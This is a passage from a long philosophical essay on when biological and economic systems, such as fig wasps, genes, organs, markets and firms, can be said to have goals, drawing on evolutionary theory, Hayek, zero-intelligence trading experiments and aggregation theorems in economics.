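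With a second mother in the fig, sons become more valuable because they can also mate with the other female's daughters. Suppose the other mother lays 25 sons and 75 daughters. The first mother's score is the number of her own daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If she also has 25 sons and 75 daughters, she scores 75 for her daughters and 75 for her sons' half of the 150 matings, or 150 in total. With 15 sons and 85 daughters she scores 145, and with 35 sons and 65 daughters about 147. Neither mother can do better than 25 percent sons as long as the other also has 25 percent.

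By this reasoning, when there are n mothers, the proportion of sons should be (n − 1)/2n. Hamilton later lowered the prediction for wasps, because inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons. His correction multiplies the first formula by (4n − 2)/(4n − 1). The typical observed values below are round figures from *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*.

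| Mothers in the fig | Simple prediction | Allowing for inbreeding | Typically observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just enough sons | Just enough sons | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 35% | 40% |

Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, argue that biologists have exaggerated how well the wasps fit the theory. They compared 36 data sets from 25 species. The proportion of sons nearly always rose with the number of mothers in a fig, as predicted, but generally by too little. Most studies also report averages for whole figs, whereas the theory is about what each mother does.

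Fig wasps may not be counting one another. A mother usually lays mostly sons first and then mostly daughters. In a crowded fig she lays fewer eggs, so the proportion of sons rises automatically. That can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have made some wasps unable to reproduce, by cutting off their egg-laying organs or irradiating them, and then put a mother in a fig with them. In the two species tested, she still had more sons than she would have had alone.

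Some wasps have sex ratios far from the predicted ones. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* describes a species in which several mothers often share one host insect. Only 3.2 percent of the offspring were male, and each mother had about 0.8 sons however many other mothers were present. Kinship among the mothers might explain some of this, though existing models suggested that its effect would be small. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship*, later modeled how a mother should respond to both the number of other mothers and their relatedness to her. The kinship explanation can be tested on new data by putting sisters together. If it explained only the old data, a skeptic could fairly complain that biologists will always find some new circumstance to account for a failed prediction.

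### Unity of purpose

These predictions treat the wasp as one agent with one goal. Okasha thinks this is legitimate only if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose. As Wilson reports, an organism has this unity when its different traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its fitness.

Bodies usually meet this condition, and Hamilton's rule shows why. The cells of a dog all descend from one fertilized egg, so their relatedness is 1, and selection favors any sacrifice by a liver cell if the benefit is greater than the cost. A liver cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the dog's eggs or sperm, and most genes have the same 50 percent chance of getting into each one. What helps one part leave copies therefore generally helps the rest.

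Members of a group are usually less closely related and can reproduce at each other's expense. Biologists once thought a worker bee's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that the situation is more complicated, because the workers collectively control the queen.

Gardner accepts a group as an agent only if selection among its members is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. A white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can then be described either as maximizing its inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection. If a herd of cloned deer all run fast, Okasha would call their speed an adaptation of each deer rather than of the herd, because there is nothing social about it. Gardner replies that the best speed is the same for the deer and the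 herd, so both descriptions make the same prediction. He seems to be right if prediction is all we want.

### When genes pull in different directions

A male fruit fly with one copy of a gene usually passes it to about half his offspring. If the gene is Segregation Distorter, he can pass it to 95 percent or more, because most of the sperm that lack it fail to develop properly.

Suppose the distorter also reduces the male fly's offspring from 100 to 80. It reaches 95 percent of those 80, or 76, whereas an ordinary gene would have reached 50 of the original 100. The distorter therefore spreads even though it harms the fly. Genes on his other chromosomes now reach only 40 offspring instead of 50, so selection favors any that suppress the distorter, and geneticists have found such suppressors.

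A biologist who treated the fly as a single agent would have trouble saying what it was trying to do, because destroying half of its own sperm doesn't serve its fitness. If she treated the distorter as one agent and the rest of the genome as another, she could explain both the destruction and the suppressors.

Conflict can even arise between the two copies of the same gene in one embryo. By taking less food from its mother, a young mammal might lose one future offspring but enable her later young, by a different father, to have three more in total. The copy inherited from the mother has a 0.5 chance of being in each later half sibling, so its gain from restraint is 1.5 against a loss of 1, while the copy from the father has no chance of being in them and gains nothing. A biologist who treated the young animal as one agent would use its overall relatedness to the half siblings, 0.25, and predict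 that it takes the food, because the gain from restraint would be only 0.75. In mice, a gene that promotes growth before birth is active mainly in the copy from the father, and a gene that counteracts it mainly in the copy from the mother.

Gardner argues that the agents here must be individual pieces of DNA. A type of gene can't have a mother's or a father's interests, because it comes from the mother in some animals and from the father in others. He therefore disagrees with Dawkins, who used "selfish gene" to mean the type. In Gardner's view, a gene's goal is inclusive fitness, so it may be altruistic toward copies of itself in other bodies.

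Wilson objects that unity of purpose is a matter of degree. People also have conflicting motives, and we still treat them as agents. Some flowering plants fail to make pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, small structures that plants generally pass on through seeds rather than pollen. Okasha says this sterility can be a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why we can't say the plant tolerates it.

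We can say that, but we could say the same of any harm to a plant. The gene-level description gives a botanist something to look for. Nuclear genes do travel in pollen, so selection should favor those that restore pollen production, and many species have such restorer genes. Wilson is still right that a little conflict doesn't invalidate the single-agent description, since the fly with the distorter still looks for food and avoids spiders like any other fly.

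### Is it "Darwinian paranoia"?

Godfrey-Smith is more worried. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he called the agential view of evolution something of a trap because it engages mental habits that people use to deal with one another and that are hard to switch off. He borrowed the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome.

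Dennett, who thinks biologists would miss useful patterns without such language, answered in 2011 that he had expected many bad examples and found none in the book. Gardner's defense is more practical. Every scientific model includes things that don't exist, such as perfectly straight lines or fractions of a rabbit. People are also unusually good at solving problems about agents with goals, so biologists who think this way will notice effects they would miss if they looked only at gene frequencies.

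Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, tries to supply the missing bad examples. The first comes from experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some cells produce a glue that holds them together in a mat on the surface of a broth, where there is more oxygen. Then mutants appear that get the oxygen without making glue. Biologists called them cheats, because they multiply until the mat collapses. But Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats could also save the mat's lineage by swimming off and founding new mats, like reproductive cells. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle included cheats were fitter than groups from which the experimenters removed them.

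Veit's second example is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose starving cells build a structure in which some survive as spores. One strain could make working spores only with the help of other cells. In the laboratory, this "cheat" eventually mutated into a new type that could make spores alone and outcompeted the others. Corina Tarnita, a theoretical biologist, recommends the neutral terms "producers" and "non-producers", so that nobody assumes non-producers are bad for the group.

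Her advice seems sensible, but the examples are weaker evidence against agential thinking than Veit suggests. His main evidence that the word "cheat" held anyone back is that Rainey's idea looks obvious in hindsight. Rainey's idea also attributes a purpose to the cells, only a different one, and Veit allows that the mistake may only have been to call them cheats.

The worker bees are a better example of agential thinking going wrong. So is the belief, which critics attacked in the 1960s, that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the species. Gardner could reply that these biologists chose the wrong agent, and that his method requires them to justify the choice. Veit can fairly answer that if biologists must already know what selection has been acting on before they can safely name an agent, the agent may add little beyond a neat summary of what they know. For the fig wasps it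 added more, because asking what a mother should do led biologists to predict numbers that nobody had yet measured.

Godfrey-Smith also worries that thinking in terms of agents and goals can lead to mistakes in evolutionary theory. Inheritance requires only that offspring resemble their parents, as a puppy does without being a copy of either. But an agent with a long-term goal has to last long enough to achieve it, at least through copies of itself, so someone who thinks in these terms may conclude that evolution requires things that persist unchanged, such as genes.

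### Are an organism's goals more than as-if?

None of this shows that a wasp has goals of its own. Bourrat and Barron propose a rough test for whether something is a candidate for having goals. They ask what would happen if it were moved to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment. A gene moved elsewhere in the cell would not get copied, and a heart moved elsewhere in the body would die unless a surgeon connected it. A bacterium, an oak seedling or a whole beehive could usually survive and reproduce. They conclude that organisms and some colonies are candidates, while genes and hearts are only parts of candidates. Biologists can still describe the parts in terms of goals as shorthand, as when they say that the heart is for pumping blood.

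The test helps tell wholes from parts, but a forest fire would pass it, since it would keep burning and spread if someone moved it to another dry forest. Bourrat and Barron avoid this result by applying the test only to biological systems. They also accept that physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything a candidate does.

Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) go further, holding in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that there is no life without agency. Some who agree add that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. *Biological agency*, a 2025 critique, calls this added claim theoretically unsound. The critique seems right about this, but a goal could be real even if a mechanism explains it, just as a torpedo's guidance is real.

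To have a real goal, an organism seems to need a standard of success and failure that no one else has set for it. Philosophers have two main accounts of where such a standard might come from, and both begin with the functions of the organism's parts.

On the selected-effect account, a part's function is whatever its ancestors did that caused selection to favor them. A heart with a leaking valve is defective, even if it has never pumped any better, because hearts spread through the population by pumping blood and this one pumps it badly.

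On the organizational account, an organ's function depends on how the body works now. According to Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, the heart's function is to pump because the liver, lungs and other organs depend on its pumping to maintain themselves, and the heart depends on them in turn. They also need it to pump at a suitable rate, so the standard for pumping well can change from one minute to the next. A leaking valve is a defect because the rest of the body relies on it.

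The accounts usually agree, but they disagree about Segregation Distorter. Selection favored it because it destroys rival sperm, so on a simple selected-effect account, destroying them is its function. On the organizational account, it has no function in the fly because the fly's body doesn't need it. Sperm plainly have a function, but a stag doesn't need them to stay alive, so defenders of the organizational account have to extend the system to include the next generation.

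### The dog from the swamp

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact replica of him. If the lightning instead made a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living dog, this swamp dog would run after balls and bark at strangers, but it would have no parents and no evolutionary history.

On the selected-effect account, the swamp dog's heart has no function. If a valve leaks, the dog may die, but nothing in it has malfunctioned. Defenders can accept this because their theory is about hearts that exist, and no swamp dog is known to exist. They can add that history explains why ordinary dogs have hearts, while the swamp dog has one only by luck.

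On the organizational account, the heart has its function from the first beat. This is closer to a vet's view, since she would diagnose a leaking valve without asking about the dog's ancestors. The selected-effect account seems to better explain why a part exists, and the organizational account seems to better explain what counts as going wrong for this animal now, though that alone does not give anyone a reason to care.

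Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea from organs to behavior. They think that an animal's habits support one another much as its organs do, and that its goals help to keep this network going. Goal-directed behavior must start because of the goal and adjust to obstacles, and what happens next must depend on the result. If the swamp dog finds the gate shut, it digs under the fence. It stops digging when it gets the ball, or eventually gives up and does something else if it can't. A broken washing machine that repeats the same program forever meets none of these conditions. The swamp dog has no past in which to form habits, but its brain and muscles have the structure that habits would have left, which should be enough for an account based on the present.

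Even so, a dog can pursue a ball without intending to get it in Bratman's sense. Barandiaran and Rama also distinguish pursuing a goal from intending it. They say an intentional agent can reshape its own goals by committing to some and setting others aside, and they illustrate the difference with a well-known experiment on infants between 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. The infant is clearly trying to get the toy, but the habit of reaching toward A overrides what it has just seen. In Barandiaran and Rama's view, its behavior has a goal but is not fully under intentional control.

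They describe goals as attractors, states toward which behavior tends to settle, as a rolling ball settles at the low point of a surface. To account for intention, they would have to explain how an agent sticks to a decision when something else attracts it more strongly, as Bratman's planner does if she goes to her Portuguese class when she would rather stay at home. They would also have to explain how a goal can be about something that isn't there. They mention a bird that keeps migrating to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined, but a real place shaped that bird's route, so the example doesn't explain how the explorer can look for a lost city that never existed.

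Someone using the selected-effect account can start, as Dennett does, from what a signal in the brain is for, but would still have to determine whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "black dot". Even if the signal definitely meant "fly", the frog would not have decided anything, because it can't put off its snap until tomorrow or work out today what it will need for that snap.

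## Markets: coordination without a chooser

Markets differ from wasps, genes and storms because they consist of people, who have intentions in Bratman's full sense. A baker, unlike a frog, can decide in March to buy her Christmas flour in October. When a reporter writes that the market wants lower rates, somebody usually does want them. It is less clear whether a market can want anything that the people trading in it don't.

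The most famous image of a market with a purpose is the invisible hand in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith's merchant invests at home because his money is safer there, and he picks whatever trade pays best. He intends only his own gain, but Smith wrote that the hand leads him to promote his society's wealth as well. The image implies that something guides the merchant, although Smith argued that he could benefit society without guidance.

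### How prices coordinate strangers

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how this could work in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. The manager of a canning factory doesn't need to know why. She sees the higher price and uses less tin, or switches to a substitute. The substitute's price then rises too, so the people who were already using it use less of it. Soon tens of thousands of people are using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compared them to engineers who watch the hands of a few dials.

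Price adjustment looks like negative feedback. If buyers want more tin than sellers offer, the price rises until buyers want less or sellers offer more, and if tin piles up unsold, the price falls. *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (Hayek, 1968) quotes the biologist Garrett Hardin in a footnote. Hardin thought that Smith's invisible hand already contained the main idea of cybernetics.

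A tin market, though, has no dial like a thermostat's. The price tends toward the equilibrium, the level at which the amounts offered and wanted are equal, much as a marble rolls toward the bottom of a bowl. Nobody chooses the equilibrium, and it moves whenever tastes or mining costs change.

### Hayek's two kinds of order

Hayek used two Greek words to distinguish orders that have a purpose from orders that don't. A *taxis*, such as a household or a business, is an arrangement that somebody makes for some end. A *cosmos* forms by itself from the regular behavior of its parts. Hayek held that a cosmos has no purpose, although people can use it for many purposes, including conflicting ones.

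Hayek thought that the word "economy" hid this difference. A household is an economy in the strict sense, because it divides its means among ends that it has ranked. A national economy is a network of many such economies. In a 1976 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he wrote that the market order "serves no such single order of ends". He wanted to call it a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb meaning both to exchange and to turn from enemy into friend.

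The weaker of Hayek's two reasons for denying that a market has a purpose is that nobody made it deliberately. Nobody made hearts deliberately either, yet hearts are for pumping blood. Hayek also wrote that social institutions had prevailed over the alternatives because they dealt better with scattered knowledge. On the selected-effect account, that would be enough to give prices a function, and in 1945 he said that the "real function" of the price system was to communicate information.

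His other, stronger reason is that a market has no ranking of ends. Some tin goes into hospital equipment and some into toy soldiers, and nothing in the market settles which matters more. Uses can be ranked by what people will pay for them, but that ranking changes if money moves from the sick to toy collectors, even if everybody's wants stay the same. A household's ranking of its ends doesn't depend on prices and incomes in this way.

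It is hard to describe markets without implying that they have purposes. Hayek warned against words that imply "anthropomorphic or personalised explanations of social institutions", but later in the same essay he wrote that competition "aims at" producing goods at the lowest possible cost.

Hayek also concluded that, since luck and unforeseeable circumstances partly determine what each person earns, it is a mistake to make the market itself conform to an ideal of distributive justice. A weaver whose trade collapses may be badly off, but the market has not wronged him, because it didn't decide anything. That seems right, but it doesn't absolve legislators, who have intentions and can foresee that some weavers will go hungry. Hayek allowed that a government could help people who can't earn a minimum income, as long as it did so outside the market.

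### Traders who bid at random

Smith's merchant looks for the best return. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how well a market would work with traders who don't try to maximize profit.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the setup. Each market had 12 traders. Buyers knew only what each unit of an unnamed good was worth to them, and sellers knew only what each unit would cost them. Buyers could call out bids and sellers could call out asking prices at any time. When a bid and an asking price met or crossed, the two traded at whichever price came first, and all other offers lapsed. Economists call this a continuous double auction, and Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that people trading in one soon settle near the equilibrium price.

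Gode and Sunder ran the auction with business students and with two kinds of program. The unconstrained programs picked any price from 1 to 200 at random, so they might pay 150 for something worth 40 to them. The constrained programs also picked at random, but only from prices at which they would not lose money. Neither kind remembered or learned anything.

The researchers measured efficiency, meaning the traders' gains as a share of the largest gains possible. If a buyer values a unit at $100 and it costs the seller $20, their trade creates a gain of $80, whatever price they agree on. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies for five markets with different costs and values.

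| Market | Random, losses allowed | Random, no losses | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Second | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Third | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Fourth | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Fifth | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

The random traders that avoided losses did about as well as the students, and in the fifth market they did better. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the program's strategy took one line of code, and that he and Gode were so sure there was a mistake that they spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

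A small example shows why random bidding can work so well. Suppose a second buyer values a unit at $60 and a second seller's cost is $70. Ideally these two stay out, and the $100 buyer trades with the $20 seller for a gain of $80. If the $60 buyer gets the $20 unit instead, the $100 buyer can still buy from the $70 seller. The two trades then gain $40 and $30, for a total of about 88 percent of the maximum. That mistake is fairly unlikely, because a buyer who picks numbers up to 100 usually outbids one who picks numbers up to 60. Sunder reports that in a simple model with one ideal trade and an unlimited supply of traders who ought to stay out, expected efficiency never falls below about 80 percent.

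The example assumes that everyone keeps bidding until no profitable trade is left. If the $100 buyer gave up after losing the first unit, the gains would be only $40, or 50 percent. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes the assumption that traders can keep drawing new random prices, and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient result. Learning, which made little difference when traders could redraw, helps a great deal when they can't.

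Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction rather than the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the rule against losses isn't part of any auction. An organizer can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but can't know what the good is worth to her. The traders themselves have to refuse to lose money, and in the table's fourth market this doubled efficiency, from 49 to 98 percent. Sunder later wrote that traders do need the judgment to avoid losses, though he considers this such a weak form of rationality that it hardly differs from a budget limit.

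Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. Within a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. They imagine a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a wheat contract, the next pays $371, the third pays $736, and the last pays $514, which is close to the equilibrium price. Nobody would say that the price had settled, especially if the same thing happened every day. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten had earlier argued that even the average price comes close to equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep. The efficiency result therefore holds up much better than the price result.

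The auction is highly efficient with students, with their own varied trading programs and with random bidders. This looks like plasticity, but it doesn't show that efficiency is the auction's goal, because the only things in the auction that respond to a missed gain are traders who could profit from it. At a 1990 tournament in Santa Fe, the winning program, by Todd Kaplan, let others negotiate until a bid and an asking price were close, then took the deal. In later simulations, where successful strategies became more common, programs like Kaplan's did well individually but made the whole worse off, like the defectors who took over a population of cooperators. Once these programs were in the majority, efficiency fell, presumably because too few traders were left to negotiate, and nothing in the auction corrected the fall for the sake of efficiency.

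### An economy that contradicts itself

Perhaps a market has a different kind of goal. If every consumer is rational, the economy as a whole might behave like one rational consumer whose preferences combine everyone's. Economists can test this by checking whether total purchases are consistent, without asking what anyone is thinking.

Suppose Rosa and Tom have $6 each to spend on bread and cheese. Rosa wants three loaves before she buys any cheese, and Tom wants three cheeses before he buys any bread.

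| | Loaf $2, cheese $1 | Loaf $1, cheese $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 3 loaves, no cheese | 3 loaves, 1½ cheeses |
| Tom | 1½ loaves, 3 cheeses | No loaves, 3 cheeses |
| Total | 4½ loaves, 3 cheeses | 3 loaves, 4½ cheeses |

Rosa's choices are consistent. When bread was cheap, she could have bought her other basket for $3 but chose the one with cheese, so she evidently prefers it. When bread was expensive, the basket with cheese would have cost $7.50, which she couldn't afford. Tom's choices are also consistent, but he prefers the basket he buys when bread is expensive.

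Their totals are inconsistent. Together they always spend $12. When bread was expensive, the total they bought when cheese was expensive would have cost 3 × $2 + 4½ × $1 = $10.50, so they could have bought it but didn't. When cheese was expensive, the total they bought when bread was expensive would also have cost $10.50, and they didn't buy it either. A single shopper who did this would seem to prefer each basket to the other, violating the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who picks x when y is affordable never picks y when x is affordable.

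The contradiction arises because prices affect how much money each of them has left over. Expensive bread takes all of Rosa's money, while cheap cheese leaves Tom with $3, which he spends on bread. So together they buy more bread when it is expensive.

This can also reverse the feedback in a market. Suppose that Rosa and Tom each get their money by selling two loaves and two cheeses. When everything is priced at $1.50, each earns $6. Rosa buys three loaves and a cheese, Tom buys a loaf and three cheeses, and nothing is left over. If a loaf rises to $1.60 and a cheese falls to $1.40, each still earns $6, but together they want slightly more than the four loaves available, so the price of bread rises further. At $2 a loaf, they want four and a half. The equilibrium exists but is unstable, because once the price moves away from it, the feedback pushes the price further away.

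### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu result

Rosa and Tom are not a freak case. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that rational consumers can produce almost any pattern of total demand. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, sets out Debreu's version. Each consumer has ordinary, well-behaved preferences and starts with some of every good. Excess demand, Z(p), is the amount of each good that consumers want at prices p, minus the amount they already have, summed over everybody. It has three properties:

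- It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never causes a sudden jump.
- p · Z(p) = 0, which means that people pay for whatever they buy by selling something of equal value. This is Walras' law.
- Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive number λ, so nothing changes if all prices double.

Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, some group of rational consumers has exactly that excess demand at all prices above a minimum, which can be as low as one likes. The consumers' rationality therefore doesn't guarantee that their combined demand satisfies the weak axiom, that there is only one equilibrium, or that prices move toward it.

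The theorem shows that we can't infer that an economy acts like a rational consumer just because every consumer in it is rational. This is a claim about what could happen, and a particular economy may still behave consistently.

### When individuals do add up

Total demand does behave like one person's under some conditions. W. M. Gorman showed the best-known case in 1953. If everybody would spend an extra dollar in the same way, total demand depends only on total income, whoever has it. Rosa and Tom don't meet this condition. When bread is expensive, Rosa would spend an extra dollar on cheese if she already had her three loaves, while Tom would spend it on bread if he already had his three cheeses. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that very few kinds of preferences satisfy Gorman's condition.

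Another condition allows tastes to differ. Each person must buy twice as much of everything if given twice the money, and must receive a fixed share of total income, whatever happens to prices. Rosa and Tom have fixed shares, since each always has $6, but they don't meet the first requirement, because with $12 Rosa would still want only three loaves. In real economies, shares usually change with prices. A rise in the price of wheat, for example, makes farmers richer. Mantel showed in 1976 that without fixed shares, meeting the first requirement does not help.

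Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that total demand can still be just as badly behaved when everybody has the same preferences and almost the same income. The problem disappears only if their incomes are exactly equal.

Differences among consumers can make total demand better behaved than similarity does. Werner Hildenbrand showed that if each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population than the one below it, total demand for each good falls as its price rises, even when some individuals' demand does not, and there is a single, stable equilibrium. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which very widely spread preferences also make total demand well-behaved, even if consumers don't maximize anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. Kirman notes that Hildenbrand's original assumption about incomes was not realistic, though Hildenbrand later argued on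 empirical grounds that demand for a good should generally fall as its price rises.

Like Gode and Sunder's results, these show that an economy can behave in an orderly way because of how its many people differ or how they meet. Orderly behavior is therefore poor evidence that either the people or the economy are maximizing anything.

### The representative agent

Many economists have avoided the problem by treating all the consumers in an economy as one representative agent, whose choices stand for everybody's, and working out what that agent would do. This guarantees that the combined choices are orderly, but in many such models no trade takes place because the agent has no one to trade with.

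Kirman argues that the representative can mislead even when it fits the data perfectly. If a new rule affects only some people, the representative who matched everyone's total purchases before the change may not match them afterward. He cites a study of stricter limits on buying shares with borrowed money. The limits would have affected only some investors, so economists who used the old representative to predict the reaction would have got the wrong answer.

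A representative consumer can buy exactly what a group buys in total and still rank one situation above another when everyone in the group prefers the second. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984, using two people who each received a fixed share of total income.

This is possible because total spending doesn't show how far each person's money goes. Suppose prices and incomes change in two steps. Rosa comes out a dollar ahead and Tom a dollar behind in the first step, and the reverse happens in the second. The representative has no net gain at either step. But if Rosa gains her dollar when the things she would buy with it are cheap and loses it when they are expensive, she is better off overall, and the same can be true of Tom. If we then take a few cents from each of them, the representative is worse off while both are still better off. Under Gorman's condition this can't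 happen, because an extra dollar always goes equally far for everyone.

So a government that chose policies to fit the "preferences" of a representative agent could make every citizen worse off. A representative agent that predicts purchases well may be useful for forecasting, but its "preferences" carry no moral weight unless they match those of actual people.

Treating an economy as one consumer can also create puzzles. In the United States, total consumption responds less to changes in income than a single forward-looking consumer's should. Some economists tried to explain this by assuming that consumer reasons in a more elaborate way about the very distant future. Kirman prefers a model by Richard Clarida, in which people of different ages smooth their own spending and save for retirement. Their total spending is about as smooth as the real total, without the assumption that anyone plans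 a century ahead.

Jackson and Yariv ask whether a group can have the same kind of preferences as its members. Suppose two people will share the benefits of a reward, and each has constant relative risk aversion, which means that person's caution about gambling a tenth of the reward doesn't depend on its size. One has a relative risk aversion of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If we average their utilities with equal weights, the group's relative risk aversion falls from 0.5 for a reward of 1 to about 0.27 for a reward of 32, so the group becomes less cautious as the reward grows, although neither member does.

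Jackson and Yariv prove a stricter condition for cases where each person receives a separate reward. A representative then exists only if utility rises in a straight line with consumption, so that an extra dollar matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Economists almost never assume this. The paper's title slightly overstates its result, because in the shared-reward example the average is a valid utility function, though not of the type economists had assumed.

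### Impossible to exploit, but without a utility function

According to an old argument, anything without consistent preferences will lose money. A man who would pay a dollar to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for tea can repeat these trades until he is broke. Since businesses and traders look hard for chances to profit from such inconsistencies, one might expect any market that survives to have consistent preferences, and so a utility function.

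A dealer can't exploit Rosa and Tom, even though, judging by their totals, they seem to prefer each basket to the other. Suppose they have what they bought when bread was expensive, and the dealer offers them one and a half cheeses for one and a half loaves, plus a small fee. Rosa won't give up any of her three loaves for cheese. Tom already has his three cheeses and would rather keep his bread. They also both refuse the reverse swap if they start with the other total. The contradiction exists only in their combined choices, and the dealer has to trade with each of them separately.

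Suppose a group accepts a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. No series of these changes can return the group to where it started, because by then at least one member must be better off than at the start.

Yet the group has no utility function. Rosa and Tom have one arrangement when bread is expensive and a second when cheese is expensive. Tom would veto a move from the first to the second, and Rosa would veto a move back, so any utility function for the pair must give both arrangements the same score. If the first arrangement also gave Tom another quarter of a loaf, the vetoes would stay the same. The improved arrangement would then have to score the same as the second, and hence the same as the original first one. But the pair would gladly accept the extra bread, so the improved arrangement would also have to score higher than the original, which is a contradiction.

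A group that avoids exploitation can still miss out on gains. Suppose one offer would gain Rosa $3 and cost Tom $1, and another would gain Tom $3 and cost Rosa $1. If they veto both, each ends up $2 worse off than if they had accepted both. If they agreed in advance to accept any offer with a positive total gain, they would act as a single agent that maximizes the total. People who expect to deal with each other for years have a good reason to make such agreements, so groups may be under some pressure to acquire a utility function after all.

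That pressure is weaker among strangers, who often can't make binding promises about future offers. It also doesn't pick out a particular utility function, since Rosa might insist that her gains count double. Real markets give a veto only to the people making a trade, so a man who buys up all the bread can leave Rosa worse off without asking her. A market can thus protect each of its traders from going through cycles of trades without having any overall ranking of outcomes.

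### When the market "climbs"

Financial commentators still describe markets as if they moved on purpose. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) compared such agent metaphors ("the Nasdaq climbed higher") with object metaphors ("the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff"). They asked when commentators use each kind and whether the choice affects listeners.

In one of their four studies, they collected 1,454 descriptions of the main American share indexes from a CNBC evening program between January and June 2000. A coder classified 569 as agent metaphors, 433 as object metaphors and 452 as neither. Agent metaphors made up a larger share of the descriptions when an index had risen more that day (a correlation of 0.27), and object metaphors made up a smaller share (−0.33). The pattern was clearer on days when prices moved steadily in one direction.

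This might have been a habit left over from the long boom of the 1990s, so a second study examined 774 descriptions from the same program between October 2000 and January 2001, after the market had fallen. The descriptions still used more agent metaphors for rises than for falls. On days of steady increase the most common verbs were "jumped" and "climbed", and on days of steady decline they were "fell" and "tumbled".

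People seem to see effort in upward movement whether or not they like it, perhaps because they associate climbing with animals rather than with objects like stones. Morris and colleagues asked 70 Stanford students to describe price charts aloud, as if to friends on the phone. They told some students that the charts showed the Nasdaq, an indicator of local jobs, and others that they showed an energy index that rose with shortages and blackouts. The students described rises as more active and driven from within than falls, whether or not a rise was good news.

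Only the remaining study tested whether the metaphors affect what people expect. Cornell undergraduates looked at Nasdaq prices for six days, and each day came with a short comment that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or neither. Prices rose on three of the days and fell on the other three. Some students saw the prices as a chart and others as a table of numbers. All the students then predicted the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher).

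Among students who saw charts, predictions were 1.5 points higher after a rise than after a fall when the comments used agent metaphors, but only about half a point higher when they used object metaphors or plain descriptions. Students who read that the market had climbed were therefore more inclined to expect it to keep climbing. They had no good reason to expect this, because economists have found that daily share price movements are close to a random walk, in which today's direction doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

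Morris and colleagues think that "climbed" made students picture a creature with a goal, much as Heider and Simmel's film made viewers see a triangle as a bully. But the students may just have taken the word as a hint that the commentator expected the rise to continue. The metaphors most affected what students thought the commentator believed, and when the researchers controlled for this, the effect on the students' own predictions disappeared.

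The researchers reply that a hint would work equally well with a table, but the metaphors mattered mainly with charts, where readers can see the price go up. For the students' own predictions, however, this difference between charts and tables was small enough to be due to chance. The paper also reports 64 participants, while its statistical tests imply about 108, which makes it harder to judge how precise the results are. The effect on expectations is plausible, but a single experiment with students is weak evidence for it, and the experiment doesn't show whether the students were imagining a determined market or only a confident commentator.

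## Firms: from as-if maximizers to group agents

Economists say that a firm maximizes its profit, though they would never say that a market is trying to climb. In textbook theory, a bakery keeps hiring until another baker would cost as much in wages as he would bring in. HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* describes two studies, one at Oxford in 1939 and one by R. A. Lester in 1946, that found little sign of such reasoning. Many firms set prices by routinely adding a margin to their costs, and it was hard to find the fall in employment that theory predicted when wages rose. If managers don't calculate in this way, "firms maximize profit" is an as-if attribution, and economists need some reason to expect it to work.

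### Survival without maximizing

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) looked for that reason in competition. He pointed out that "maximize profit" is useless advice when nobody can foresee results. One plan may offer a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of heavy losses, and neither is the maximum. But firms stay in business if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended.

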